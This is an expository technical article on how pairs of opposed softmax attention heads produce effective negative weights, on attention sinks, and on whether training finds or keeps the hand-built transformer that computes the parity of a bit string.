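# Negative attention weights in softmax transformers: how contributions are cancelled, and when training finds or keeps the solution

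## Softmax attention, signed weights, and what surviving training means

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, and passes information between them through attention. In the standard version, each attention unit, or head, computes a weighted average over the sequence, using a function called softmax to make every weight positive and the weights add up to one. A negative weight would subtract an item's contribution from the total, but a softmax head cannot produce one. Some tasks require subtraction, such as comparing two positions, removing a background that all positions share, or cancelling a prediction that another part of the network has made in the wrong place. A transformer can still subtract by combining heads whose outputs point in opposite directions, so that it behaves as though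 some of its weights were negative.

We can use algebra to work out whether a transformer can represent such a combination, but we need experiments to learn whether training finds it. Gradient descent, which trains the network by adjusting its parameters in small steps that reduce its error, often doesn't find a combination that the network can represent.

### Heads, scores and circuits

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the usual vocabulary for what happens next. Each position has a vector called the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added to it so far. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its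 own contribution to the stream. This is equivalent to the textbook description, in which the heads' results are stacked and multiplied by one large output matrix, because that matrix can be split into one block per head. Heads can cancel each other because their contributions are added. If one head adds a vector at some position and another adds its negative, the stream there is the same as if neither had acted.

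Write xⱼ for the stream vector at position j. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the inner product of the query at i with the key at each position j, usually with a fixed rescaling. The result is the attention score sᵢⱼ. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

In most language models the sum covers only the positions up to i, because a token may not attend to later ones. The exponential of any number is positive, so even a negative score yields a positive weight. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 become weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Subtracting ten from all three scores does not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

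The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the average by its output matrix. This adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M xⱼ to the stream at position i, where M is the product of the output and value matrices. Elhage and colleagues split this expression into two parts. The QK circuit, built from the query and key matrices, determines the weights Aᵢⱼ, and so where the head attends. The OV circuit, which is M, determines what an attended position adds to the output. They suggested a thought experiment that justifies treating the two separately, in which we run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens. The algebra of signed weights below is linear in the same sense, since contributions add once the patterns are fixed, even though the patterns change with the input.

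### One head can only average

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the head's output is a convex combination of the vectors M xⱼ and lies in the region they enclose. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves this in one line and notes that attention therefore interpolates between its values and does not extrapolate beyond them. If two positions hold the values 3 and 5, a head can return any number between 3 and 5, but not their difference, 2.

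Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, proved that a convex combination, which is what a single softmax head computes, cannot represent exclusive or, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They added that networks with several heads and layers can represent it. They replaced softmax with a normalisation that subtracts the mean score and divides by the spread, which allows negative weights. In one of their experiments, the network had to point to the smallest, first or largest number in a sequence, depending on the input. The softmax models learned this task, but over a narrower range of settings than the models without the convex constraint.

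A softmax head can put a minus sign in one place, its OV circuit. Many heads copy, meaning that they raise the prediction of whatever token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues detected copying through the eigenvalues of the full path from input token through the OV circuit to output prediction. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own prediction, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) restates the idea in terms of features, which are directions in the stream that stand for some property. A copying head turns the feature for "X is present" into the feature for "say X". Reversing the sign of M makes the head an anti-copying head, which lowers the prediction of the tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mainly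 to the present token, and suggested that these heads may delete information from the stream.

But M is the same for every position and every input, so a head with a negative OV circuit subtracts everything it attends to, in proportion to the positive attention weights. It cannot subtract one position while adding another. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights*, point out that such a head also partly deletes tokens that the model needs. Their Cog Attention instead takes the sign from the query–key score. Another design, Differential Transformer, subtracts one softmax pattern from another within each head. In an unmodified transformer, adding one position while subtracting another requires a second head.

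### Two opposed heads make signed weights

Take two heads in the same layer. The first has OV circuit aM and the second −bM, where a and b are positive numbers. For a given query, let P be the first head's row of attention weights and Q the second's. Together they add

a Σⱼ Pⱼ M xⱼ − b Σⱼ Qⱼ M xⱼ = Σⱼ (aPⱼ − bQⱼ) M xⱼ

The pair acts like one head with OV circuit M and effective weights w = aP − bQ. The weight on position j is positive if aPⱼ exceeds bQⱼ and negative if aPⱼ is less than bQⱼ.

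Every row w of real numbers has the form aP − bQ, where a and b are positive and P and Q are possible softmax rows. The positive part of w keeps its positive entries, the negative part keeps the absolute values of its negative entries, and both are zero elsewhere, so w is the first part minus the second. Softmax never gives an exact zero, but adding the same small positive constant c to every entry of both parts makes all entries strictly positive without changing the difference. If the two resulting rows sum to a and b, dividing each by its sum gives P and Q.

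For w = (0.5, −0.5, 0) and c = 0.1 the steps are these:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target row w | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive part plus c | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | a = 0.8 |
| Negative part plus c | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | b = 0.8 |
| P | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Q | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 0.8P − 0.8Q | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

These attention patterns require only modest score differences. In the first head, the score at position 1 must exceed the other two by ln 6, about 1.8. The second head needs the same lead at position 2. The third position receives an eighth of each head's attention but has no effect on the output, so reading attention maps one head at a time can be misleading.

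The choice of c is free, but a smaller c requires a larger lead in the scores, and a larger c requires larger OV circuits. With c = 0.01, the OV circuits shrink to a = b = 0.53, but the lead has to grow to about 3.9, and it goes to infinity as c approaches zero. A large c allows nearly flat patterns, but the large OV circuits mostly cancel. The derivation proves that softmax itself doesn't prevent signed weights. Because it assumes that each QK circuit can compute the scores it needs from the contents of the stream, it doesn't prove that a given network can compute which position should get which sign.

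### The row sum is fixed

Each row of P and Q sums to one, so each row of effective weights sums to a − b. Since a and b come from the OV circuits, which are the same for every query, all the rows a given pair produces have the same sum. A single pair therefore cannot give one query the weights (0.5, −0.5, 0), which sum to 0, and another query the weights (0.5, 0, 0), which sum to 0.5.

Equal totals are also enough. If a is larger than the sum of the positive entries in every desired row, c can vary from row to row so that each first list adds up to a. The second lists then all add up to the same b. For example, with a = b = 0.8, a query that needs the weaker contrast (0.2, −0.2, 0) takes c = 0.2, and the patterns become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). When tokens attend only backwards, the first position attends only to itself, so both heads give it a weight of one and its effective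 weight is fixed at a − b whatever the scores.

Suppose each M xⱼ is a shared vector u plus a part dⱼ specific to position j. The pair's output is then (a − b)u + Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ, so the shared part cancels when a equals b. For example, suppose the three positions have values 10.4, 9.8 and 10.1 along some direction. The averages under P and Q are 10.29 and 9.91, both mostly the shared value of about 10. With a and b both 0.8, the pair returns 0.8 times their difference, which is 0.3, exactly half the gap between the first two positions. If a were 1 and b still 0.8, the output would also include about 2 from the shared value, much more than that signal. The two OV circuits therefore need to be balanced to remove a shared background and unbalanced to let it through.

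### A head cannot switch off

The sum-to-one rule also affects how a network uses a pair only some of the time, because a head with nothing useful to add for a query must still distribute a full unit of attention. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (Liu, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) states that no choice of scores can bring a head's output to zero unless the relevant values are themselves zero. That is slightly too strong, because if one position holds a vector and another holds its exact negative, equal weights also give zero. But this cancellation depends on the values in the sequence and would have to hold afresh for every input.

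A simpler option is for a head to put almost all its weight on a position whose value vector is near zero, so that the head adds almost nothing. A position that receives a lot of attention from many queries is called an attention sink. In language models it is often the first token, whose value vector is close to zero according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026). In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) give a bound on the length of the sink's value vector. If a head places at least 1 − ε of its weight on one position, and its output has length at most δ, then the value vector at that position has length at most (δ + εV)/(1 − ε), where V is the length of the longest value vector in the sequence. For example, if the sink receives 95 per cent of the weight, the longest value vector has length 1 and the output has length at most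 0.01, then the sink's value vector has length at most about 0.06.

Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head on a task it could solve either with a sink whose value was near zero or with a cancellation spread over several values. The inputs were random vectors. The head had to output zero for those on one side of a fixed plane and reproduce the rest. Across the runs they tested, training produced the sink.

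For some tasks, a single softmax head must attend to the marker at the start of the sequence. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a head that must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. The head uses the same OV circuit in both cases. If it put appreciable weight on ordinary tokens at non-trigger positions, the circuit would have to shrink their contents to almost nothing, but it has to pass on those contents when the trigger appears. So as the error goes to zero, the weight at non-trigger positions must move to the start marker, which has no contents to pass on. The head no longer needs the marker if softmax is replaced with a rule that sets negative scores to zero and does not normalise the rest. Ran-Milo constructs an exact solution for this case in which the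 marker gets no attention. Trained language models also contain heads of this kind. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code and dormant on ordinary prose.

The theorem covers networks with one head per layer. Two opposed heads could solve the same task with no sink at the non-trigger positions. Both would spread their attention identically over the ordinary tokens, so that with a = b their contributions cancel exactly, and at the trigger only the subtracting head would move its attention to the start marker. But when Ran-Milo trained a network with two layers of two heads each, all the heads developed strong sinks. Along with the toy task of Fesser and colleagues, this is early evidence that training tends to produce a null token rather than a cancellation when either would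 work, at least in small networks where the required output is nothing.

Results from changing the attention formula support the view that normalisation causes these sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that adding one to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one, cut the attention on the first token from 65 to 3.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues instead keep softmax and multiply each head's output by a learned gate between zero and one. Some sinks, however, contribute to the head's output instead of switching it off. In the image model DINOv2, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks whose values were less than a fifth of the usual length, and another group that had values of ordinary length and sent the same vector to many positions. The attention maps look alike, so Fesser and colleagues told the groups apart by the length of the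 value and by how close the head's updates at different positions were to multiples of a single vector.

With a null token, the total effective weight that a pair of opposed heads puts on the other positions can vary from query to query. Weight on the null token counts towards each head's sum of one but adds nothing to the output. If the two heads put shares P₀ and Q₀ on a token with M x₀ = 0, the effective weights on the remaining positions sum to a(1 − P₀) − b(1 − Q₀), which can take any value between −b and a. The effective weights over all positions, including the null token, still sum to a − b, but the pair can subtract for one query, add for another and do neither for a third.

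### When there is no single signed weight

All of this depends on the two OV circuits being multiples of one matrix. *Contribution Weights* starts from the general fact that how much an item matters in a weighted sum depends on its weight, the length of its vector and the direction of that vector relative to the others. If the first head sends position j's content in one direction and the second sends it at right angles to that, the sum is not a multiple of either direction, so no single effective weight can describe position j's two contributions.

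Intermediate cases are common. *Contribution Weights* (2026) notes that vectors at an obtuse angle cancel in part, and that only exactly opposite vectors of equal length cancel in full. Two heads may also oppose each other for some tokens and not for others. If the second head's output for token j is −λⱼ times the first's, the token's effective weight is Pⱼ − λⱼQⱼ, but the row sum is no longer constant because λⱼ varies with the token. A researcher can always choose one direction, such as the one that raises the prediction of a particular word, and add up each position's signed contribution along it, but the result holds only for that direction. Heads in different layers also complicate the analysis, because the later head reads a stream that the earlier one has already changed, so the two do not multiply the same vectors xⱼ.

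### Found by training and kept by training

The decomposition w = aP − bQ gives a way to construct weights by hand. Such a construction proves that a transformer can compute something, but whether training finds or keeps that solution are separate questions that each need their own evidence. Training finds a solution if gradient descent reaches it from a random start, and keeps it if the solution is still there after gradient descent has started at or near it. Training can easily keep a solution without being able to find it, because gradient descent may stay in a valley of the error landscape that it almost never enters from outside.

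Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning*, give a clean example of how to test the second claim. They trained a small transformer to count how often each letter in a 15-letter sequence occurs in that sequence. For example, A, D, D, C becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. The task has two different solutions. In the positional solution, the attention pattern hardly depends on the letters, and a later layer does the counting. In the semantic solution, identical letters attend more strongly to each other. To obtain each solution, Cui and colleagues set some of the parameters to zero and froze them, so that attention had access to only positions or only letters. Both versions exceeded 99.8 per cent accuracy.

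Cui and colleagues then unfroze all the parameters, which left the network free to mix the two solutions. They added random noise with a scale of 0.001 to each parameter and trained for another 100 epochs, or passes through the data, with plain stochastic gradient descent. The error fell a little further, and the attention patterns stayed positional in one solution and semantic in the other. Averaged over ten runs, the positional solution moved about 0.61 in parameter space and the semantic one about 0.46, compared with about 160 for each in the original training.

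The difference in distances may come partly from the optimiser, because the original training used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, and the follow-up did not. Cui and colleagues also describe both solutions as lying in flat regions, where gradients are small and parameters would move slowly in any case. A kept solution is one that training did not leave under the stated noise, optimiser and duration. With larger noise or a longer run, training could leave it.

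The main model of Cui and colleagues, which is simple enough to analyse mathematically, shows that training can keep a solution that it does not reliably find from a random start. The model has a single attention layer that learns to imitate a target mixing positional and semantic attention. Gradient descent settles in a positional minimum when it starts at the positional encoding, and in a semantic minimum when it starts at the target's own weights, but choosing the second start requires knowing the answer in advance. From random starts, Adam sometimes reached one minimum and sometimes the other. In larger models it reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and in a considerable number of runs it reached neither. With enough data the semantic minimum has the lower error, and they leave open whether any training procedure would reliably find the lower-error minimum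 from a random start. Training may therefore miss a solution even if its error is low, and repeated failures do not prove that the solution is unreachable, since another learning rate or network size might succeed.

Their model has one head and no learned OV circuit, so nothing in it cancels. The same procedure can test whether training keeps a cancellation between opposed heads, but it should track the effective weights and the difference a − b as well as the error and the distance travelled in parameter space. Distance can exaggerate the change because c is free, so many combinations of a, b, P and Q give the same effective row, and continued training can drift among them without altering what the pair computes. Distance can also understate the change. In the example with values near ten, raising a from 0.80 to 0.82 with b fixed is a tiny movement, but it adds about 0.2 of the shared background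 back to an output whose signal is 0.3.

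## Parity of a bit string: a subtraction built by hand that training does not find

The parity of a bit string is odd if the string contains an odd number of ones, and even otherwise. A program can compute it by reading the bits in order and flipping a stored bit at each 1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot loop over the string like this, so it has to compute the parity from all positions at once. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes parity for strings of any length. The last step is a subtraction between two opposed heads. They also trained transformers of the same shape on the task, but none learned it.

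### The construction step by step

A token called CLS, for "classification", comes before the string at position 0, and the network gives its answer there. Let n be the number of positions including CLS, so a nine-bit string has n = 10, and let k be the number of ones. The vector at position i initially encodes whether the token is 0, 1 or CLS, and encodes the position as two numbers, i/n and (−1)ⁱ. The second is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

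In the first layer, one head counts the ones and the other does nothing. The counting head's query and key matrices are zero, so all its scores are equal and every position receives a weight of 1/n. Its OV circuit passes on 1 from each position that holds a 1 and 0 from the others, so the average is k/n, where k is the number of ones. The head writes this number into the residual stream at every position. It also computes 1/n by averaging an indicator that is 1 at the CLS token and 0 elsewhere.

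Next, a feedforward layer, a small network that processes each position separately, compares k/n with the position's own i/n. Three of its units compute max(0, k − i − 1), max(0, k − i) and max(0, k − i + 1), each divided by n, and the layer adds the outer two and subtracts twice the middle one. For k = 3, position 1 gets (1 − 4 + 3)/n = 0 and position 3 gets (0 − 0 + 1)/n = 1/n. The result is always 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else. This mark does not depend on the bit at position k. It converts the count into a location, and the remaining step is to determine whether the marked position is odd or even.

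The second layer does that with two heads, both attending from CLS. In one head the score is c at odd positions and −c at even positions, where c is any positive constant, and in the other head the signs are reversed. The head that favours odd positions adds the mark to the output and the head that favours even positions subtracts it. If n is even, there are n/2 positions of each kind, so the first head gives each odd position the weight e^c / ((n/2)(e^c + e^−c)) and each even position the same expression with e^−c on top. Write P for this head's weights and Q for the other's. Since only position k has a value other than zero, the pair adds

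s = (1/n)(Pₖ − Qₖ) = (−1)^(k+1) · (e^c − e^−c) / ((n²/2)(e^c + e^−c)) = (−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c)/n²

This is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. The output layer turns s into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), which exceeds one half exactly when s is positive.

For n = 10, c = 1 and k = 3, the first head gives each odd position a weight of 0.176 and each even position 0.024, and the second head swaps these weights. The effective weights are therefore 0.152 on the five odd positions and −0.152 on the five even ones, which sum to zero. The mark has the value 0.1, so s is about 0.015 and the output probability is about 0.504. With four ones instead of three, the output probability is 0.496.

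### Why only one position carries a mark

Chiang and Cholak adapted the idea of adding odd terms and subtracting even ones from a feedforward network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986. That network handles strings of only one fixed length, but unlike the transformer, it can learn the task from a random start. Its first layer tests whether k is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to the length of the string. The second layer adds the results of the odd-numbered tests and subtracts the others. For k = 5 that gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and for k = 4 it gives 0.

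A direct translation into attention would mark all the positions from 1 to k and let the two heads compute the alternating sum. This works if n is even, because the effective weights on an odd and an even position cancel exactly. If n is odd, there is one more even position than odd ones, counting from 0. Each head's weights must sum to one, so the effective weights sum to zero, and the smaller group must receive the larger weights. For n = 9 and c = 1, each of the four odd positions has an effective weight of 0.189 and each of the five even positions has −0.152. If every mark has the value 1, each odd–even pair therefore leaves a remainder of 0.038. For even k, the total rises from 0 at k = 0 to 0.152 at k = 8, so a cutoff halfway between 0 and 0.189 would class counts of 6 and 8 as odd. One could choose a separate cutoff for each odd length, but it would have to fall within a gap of only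 2/(n + 1) of an odd position's weight.

With one mark, nothing accumulates, so the unequal weights change the size of s but not its sign. For n = 9 and c = 1, s is 0.021 for every odd count and −0.017 for every even count.

### What layer normalisation repairs

Chiang and Cholak implemented the network, and it made no errors on strings with lengths drawn from 1 to 1,000. But it gives the right answer a probability barely above one half. At n = 100, s is 0.00015 in size and that probability is 0.50004. Raising c hardly helps, since tanh(c) never exceeds 1. Even if a head gave the even positions no attention, it would still spread its attention over all the odd ones.

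Michael Hahn had shown in 2020 that this kind of weakness is general. Under his assumptions, changing one input symbol changes a transformer's output by at most order 1/n. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the outputs for two strings that differ in one bit must lie on opposite sides of 1/2, and both must get closer to 1/2 as the strings get longer. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, penalises low confidence, and for this network it approaches 1 bit per string, the same as random guessing. Multiplying s by a large constant in the output layer would fix this for any one length, but no constant is large enough for all lengths.

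Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, can remove the problem. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. Chiang and Cholak store every number together with its negative, so the mean is always zero and the subtraction changes nothing. The division does not affect the network's decisions either, because the feedforward layers have no bias terms and any change in the scores amounts to a different c. They then add a layer that sets every entry except s and −s to zero. If ε is zero, normalisation rescales these two entries to √(d/2) and −√(d/2), where d is the number of entries in the vector, however small s is. The sign of s decides which entry is positive. The output layer can then multiply by the same constant at every length, so the cross-entropy can be as low as desired.

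Hahn's bound does not apply here because it assumes operations of limited steepness, and dividing by a variance that may be almost zero is arbitrarily steep. In practice, implementations set ε above zero for numerical stability. Once the variance is far below ε, normalisation divides by a nearly constant √ε, so the output again shrinks along with s. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, normalisation with a positive ε lowered the cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy still rose towards 1 bit on longer strings.

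### Training misses it

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with two layers of two heads, supplying the construction's position encodings, i/n and (−1)ⁱ. The vectors had 16 entries, the feedforward layers had 64 hidden units, and ε was 10⁻⁵. Training started from PyTorch's default random weights and used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003. The transformers did not learn parity with these settings or many others. Chiang and Cholak don't give string lengths or accuracies for these runs. The training procedure itself worked, since a matching set-up learned a simpler task, reporting whether the string begins with a 1. However, networks trained on that task at n = 10 did hardly better than chance at n = 1,000 until the scores were multiplied by log n.

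To show why gradient descent would have trouble reaching their solution, they varied the parameter that passes on the string's ones when the first head computes k/n. At the correct value of 1, the cross-entropy is zero and the accuracy is perfect. On either side of that value, the cross-entropy oscillates so fast that even a small change in the parameter would make the solution hard to recover.

The oscillation follows from the construction. If the parameter is v instead of 1, the network marks position vk instead of k. When vk lies between two whole numbers, the mark is shared between two neighbouring positions, whose effective weights have opposite signs. For a string with k = 50 ones, v = 1.01 puts the mark at 50.5, where the two halves cancel. At v = 1.02 the mark is at 51, which gives the wrong parity, and at v = 1.04 it is at 52, which gives the right one again. The answer is reliable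 only while v is within 1/(2k) of 1. For 500 ones the margin is 0.001, or about three steps of Adam at the learning rate above, since Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step.

This result covers only one parameter of one solution. Changing several parameters together might make that solution easier to reach, and the loss might change more gradually around a different solution.

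### Sensitivity forces steep minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that no gentler solution exists for long strings. Their central measure is average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change a function's answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n, the highest possible value. For the majority function, which returns the more common bit, it grows like √n, because flipping one bit changes the answer only when the counts of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. For a function that returns the first bit, it is 1. For functions with real-valued outputs, they sum the squared changes in output instead, scaled so that a change from −1 to 1 counts as 1. By this measure, the mean of the bits has an average sensitivity of 1/n.

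The proof begins with the observation that attention dilutes each bit. On nearly all inputs, a single bit has little influence on what a layer computes, so a transformer can be highly sensitive only if its parameters are large or if layer normalisation magnifies small differences. Let B be the product, over the layers, of the largest factors by which normalisation multiplies its input, and let C be a constant that grows with the size of the parameters and position encodings. For a transformer with H heads and average sensitivity S, Hahn and Rofin show that

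C · E[B²] ≥ S/√(n log n) − H/n

where E denotes the average over all strings. For parity, S = n, so the right-hand side grows roughly like √n. With parameters of fixed size, the magnification has to grow as well.

Normalisation magnifies strongly only if the vector it receives has almost no variance. A small random perturbation of all the parameters also changes the bias terms that enter just before normalisation, and the random vector this adds almost never leaves the variance close to zero. The magnification falls, the sensitivity falls with it, and a function of low sensitivity must disagree with parity on a substantial share of strings. At n = 100, a shift of only 0.001 in the output bias of Chiang and Cholak's basic network outweighs an s of 0.00015, and the network classifies every string as odd.

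Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as the mean squared change in the output when the parameters move a given distance in a random direction. For a function with outputs of 1 and −1, they prove that the sharpness is at least S/n minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width of the vectors. The bound holds in the limit where string length first goes to infinity and the size of the perturbation then goes to zero. For parity the bound is close to 1, the change that would result if the perturbed network returned 0 for every string. The order of the limits matters because any fixed perturbation, however small, ruins the answers on long enough strings, even though a small enough perturbation is harmless at any fixed length.

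Hahn and Rofin tested this on trained transformers with two layers, two heads and vectors of 128 entries. They trained each network for 10,000 steps on batches of 1,024 random strings, all of one length between 4 and 30 bits, and used ten random starts for each function and length. They discarded the runs that did not converge and measured sharpness in the rest by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the parameters.

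| Function | Average sensitivity | Rise in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation of sharpness with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Majority | about √n | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 1/n | −0.00002 | −0.07 |

For parity, sharpness was already near its theoretical value of 1 at about 30 bits. In networks trained on 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly during training and sharpness jumped at the same moment, as one would expect if gradient descent had to enter a narrow minimum.

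The same runs show that networks can learn parity when all strings have the same short length, so the failure Chiang and Cholak reported is not universal. But Hahn and Rofin discarded the failed runs, so their figures describe only the successes. They also found it infeasible to train comparable networks on parity at the much greater lengths they used for the other functions. Their theorem describes the shape of the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. It explains why a solution for long strings is hard to find and easy to lose, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent must fail.

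Some of the difficulty may arise well before the network gets near a solution. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tensor networks, a different family of models, and includes parity as an example. It proves that no spurious local minima of minimum norm obstruct the learning of parity in these models. But from one state in which the model has half learned the task, every descent path has order at least n/2, which roughly means that the loss is almost flat in all directions. If transformers behave similarly, training has to cross a nearly flat region before it reaches a solution.

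### What trained transformers do instead

The solutions that training finds at short lengths probably contain no opposed heads. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, built a compiler that translates small programs into transformer weights, and compared compiled parity programs with trained networks. One program counts the ones with a single attention head and uses the feedforward layer to look up whether the count is odd or even. Another passes a running parity from each position to the next, one position per layer. The researchers trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The networks generalized to some longer strings, but not to strings that contained more ones than any training string.

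A lookup table fails in this way, since it has no entry for a count of 25 if the counts in training stopped at 20. This evidence comes from behaviour, not from the weights, but *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that reached a similar conclusion about the mechanism, that transformers learn parity by memorising the odd–even pattern in a feedforward layer. Uniform attention over the bits supplies the count, as in the first layer of Chiang and Cholak's network, but the learned solution has no counterpart to their second layer, where the subtraction takes place.

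Researchers disagree about how much the easy counting step helps transformers learn full parity. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) predicts that some ordinary transformer can learn it, unlike the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, because a network that mostly ignores positions will average all the inputs in its first layer. The successes at up to 30 bits fit that prediction. However, transformers do learn the parity of a small subset hidden in a longer string, as *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports for an almost unmodified architecture. Sensitivity explains this well, since the parity of three bits has an average sensitivity of 3 however long the string is. Even then, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) finds that with noisy parities, transformers often fail to minimise the loss on complex features if the data also contain a shortcut.

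### A written chain of thought lowers the sensitivity

A transformer can avoid the problem by writing down intermediate results. If it outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. The average sensitivity of a step is then constant, and the lower bound on sharpness disappears. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer with two layers and two heads this way, and its sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

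To compute parity, a chain of thought must grow in proportion to the length of the string, at least in an idealised model where each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this model in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. They proved that if the chain grows more slowly than the input, one can determine the final answer by setting some of the input bits and leaving a large share of them free. But parity can change as long as any bit is free, so such a chain cannot compute it.

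In the training experiments, with strings of 1 to 500 bits, models still succeeded when the chain contained only every second or third intermediate parity, but not when it was much sparser. Replacing the intermediate parities with meaningless dots helped far less, even when the dots far outnumbered the input bits. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the intermediate results and not from the extra computation. No step in the chain requires one head to cancel another, because each is a function of two bits that a feedforward layer can compute.

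### Later constructions put the sign in the values

Chiang and Cholak's position encoding includes i/n, so it changes with the length of the string. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence with a three-layer transformer that also avoids layer normalisation. Its first two layers compute a number for each position that is largest at position k. In the last layer, a head multiplies these numbers by a rapidly growing function of n and uses the results as attention scores, so almost all its attention falls on position k. The value at that position is (−1)ᵏ, which gives the parity.

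Here the attention weights identify position k and the value at that position supplies the sign, whereas in the earlier construction the values identify the position and the two heads' attention weights supply the sign. A single softmax head is enough for parity, with no need for opposed heads, because values can be negative even though attention weights cannot.

In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that no one-layer transformer can compute parity, even with signed weights. If we fix the last bit, each head's output is a ratio of linear functions of the other bits. The network's answer then depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of bounded degree. By a theorem of Daniel Kane, such functions have an average sensitivity of at most about √n, up to powers of log n, whereas parity's is n. The proof allows any fixed number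 of heads and any OV circuits, so it covers every arrangement of opposed heads within a single layer. To compute parity, a transformer must first compute something from the bits, such as their average, and then use it to choose where to attend. Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity with two layers, so two is the minimum.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also constructed a four-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention, no layer normalisation and position encodings that do not depend on the string's length. It works whether or not tokens can attend to later positions. The transformer divides the string into a fixed number of interleaved parts, finds the parity of each with a separate head, and combines the results in the last feedforward layer. The sign again comes from the values. They contrast this with a 2025 two-layer construction by Yang and colleagues, which needs almost no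 position information but relies on hard attention and normalisation with ε = 0, neither of which is usable in standard gradient training.

The newer constructions still depend on extreme numbers. The three-layer network has no stated limit on how fast its position encodings grow. Those in the four-layer network grow polynomially, but one entry is the tenth power of the position, which is 10²⁰ at position 100. This is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's inequality, in which large position encodings raise C and so allow high sensitivity without relying on normalisation. Both papers consist of proofs and do not establish whether training could find such weights.

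### The subtraction is not the fragile part

Hahn and Rofin's argument depends on the function a transformer computes, not on how it computes it, so the parity result doesn't show that transformers have trouble learning to subtract. A network that computed parity with a lookup table would also be at a steep minimum if the strings were long enough.

The argument also gives no reason to expect steep minima for simpler subtractions. For example, a pair of heads might have effective weights of 0.5 and −0.5 on two fixed positions and zero elsewhere. If bits are coded as 1 and −1, the average sensitivity of the output is the sum of the squared weights, 0.5, at every length. The lower bound on sharpness divides sensitivity by length, so it goes to zero as strings get longer. Most uses of a signed weight, such as removing a background or comparing two items, are more like this example than like parity.

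Even within Chiang and Cholak's network, the opposed heads tolerate much larger errors than the counting does. If the OV circuits of the two heads have unequal strengths instead of both being 1, s keeps the right sign for even n as long as the larger strength is less than e^(2c) (about 7.4 for c = 1) times the smaller. The mismatch leaves no shared background uncancelled, because the value is zero everywhere except at position k. But an error of just over 1 per cent in the parameter that computes k/n gives the wrong answer for a string with 50 ones. The difficult parts are counting exactly and producing an output that changes completely whenever the count changes by one.

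### Starting from the constructed weights

No known experiment starts gradient descent at Chiang and Cholak's weights, so whether training would keep this solution is an open question. In their own test, they changed one parameter and measured the loss without training the model.

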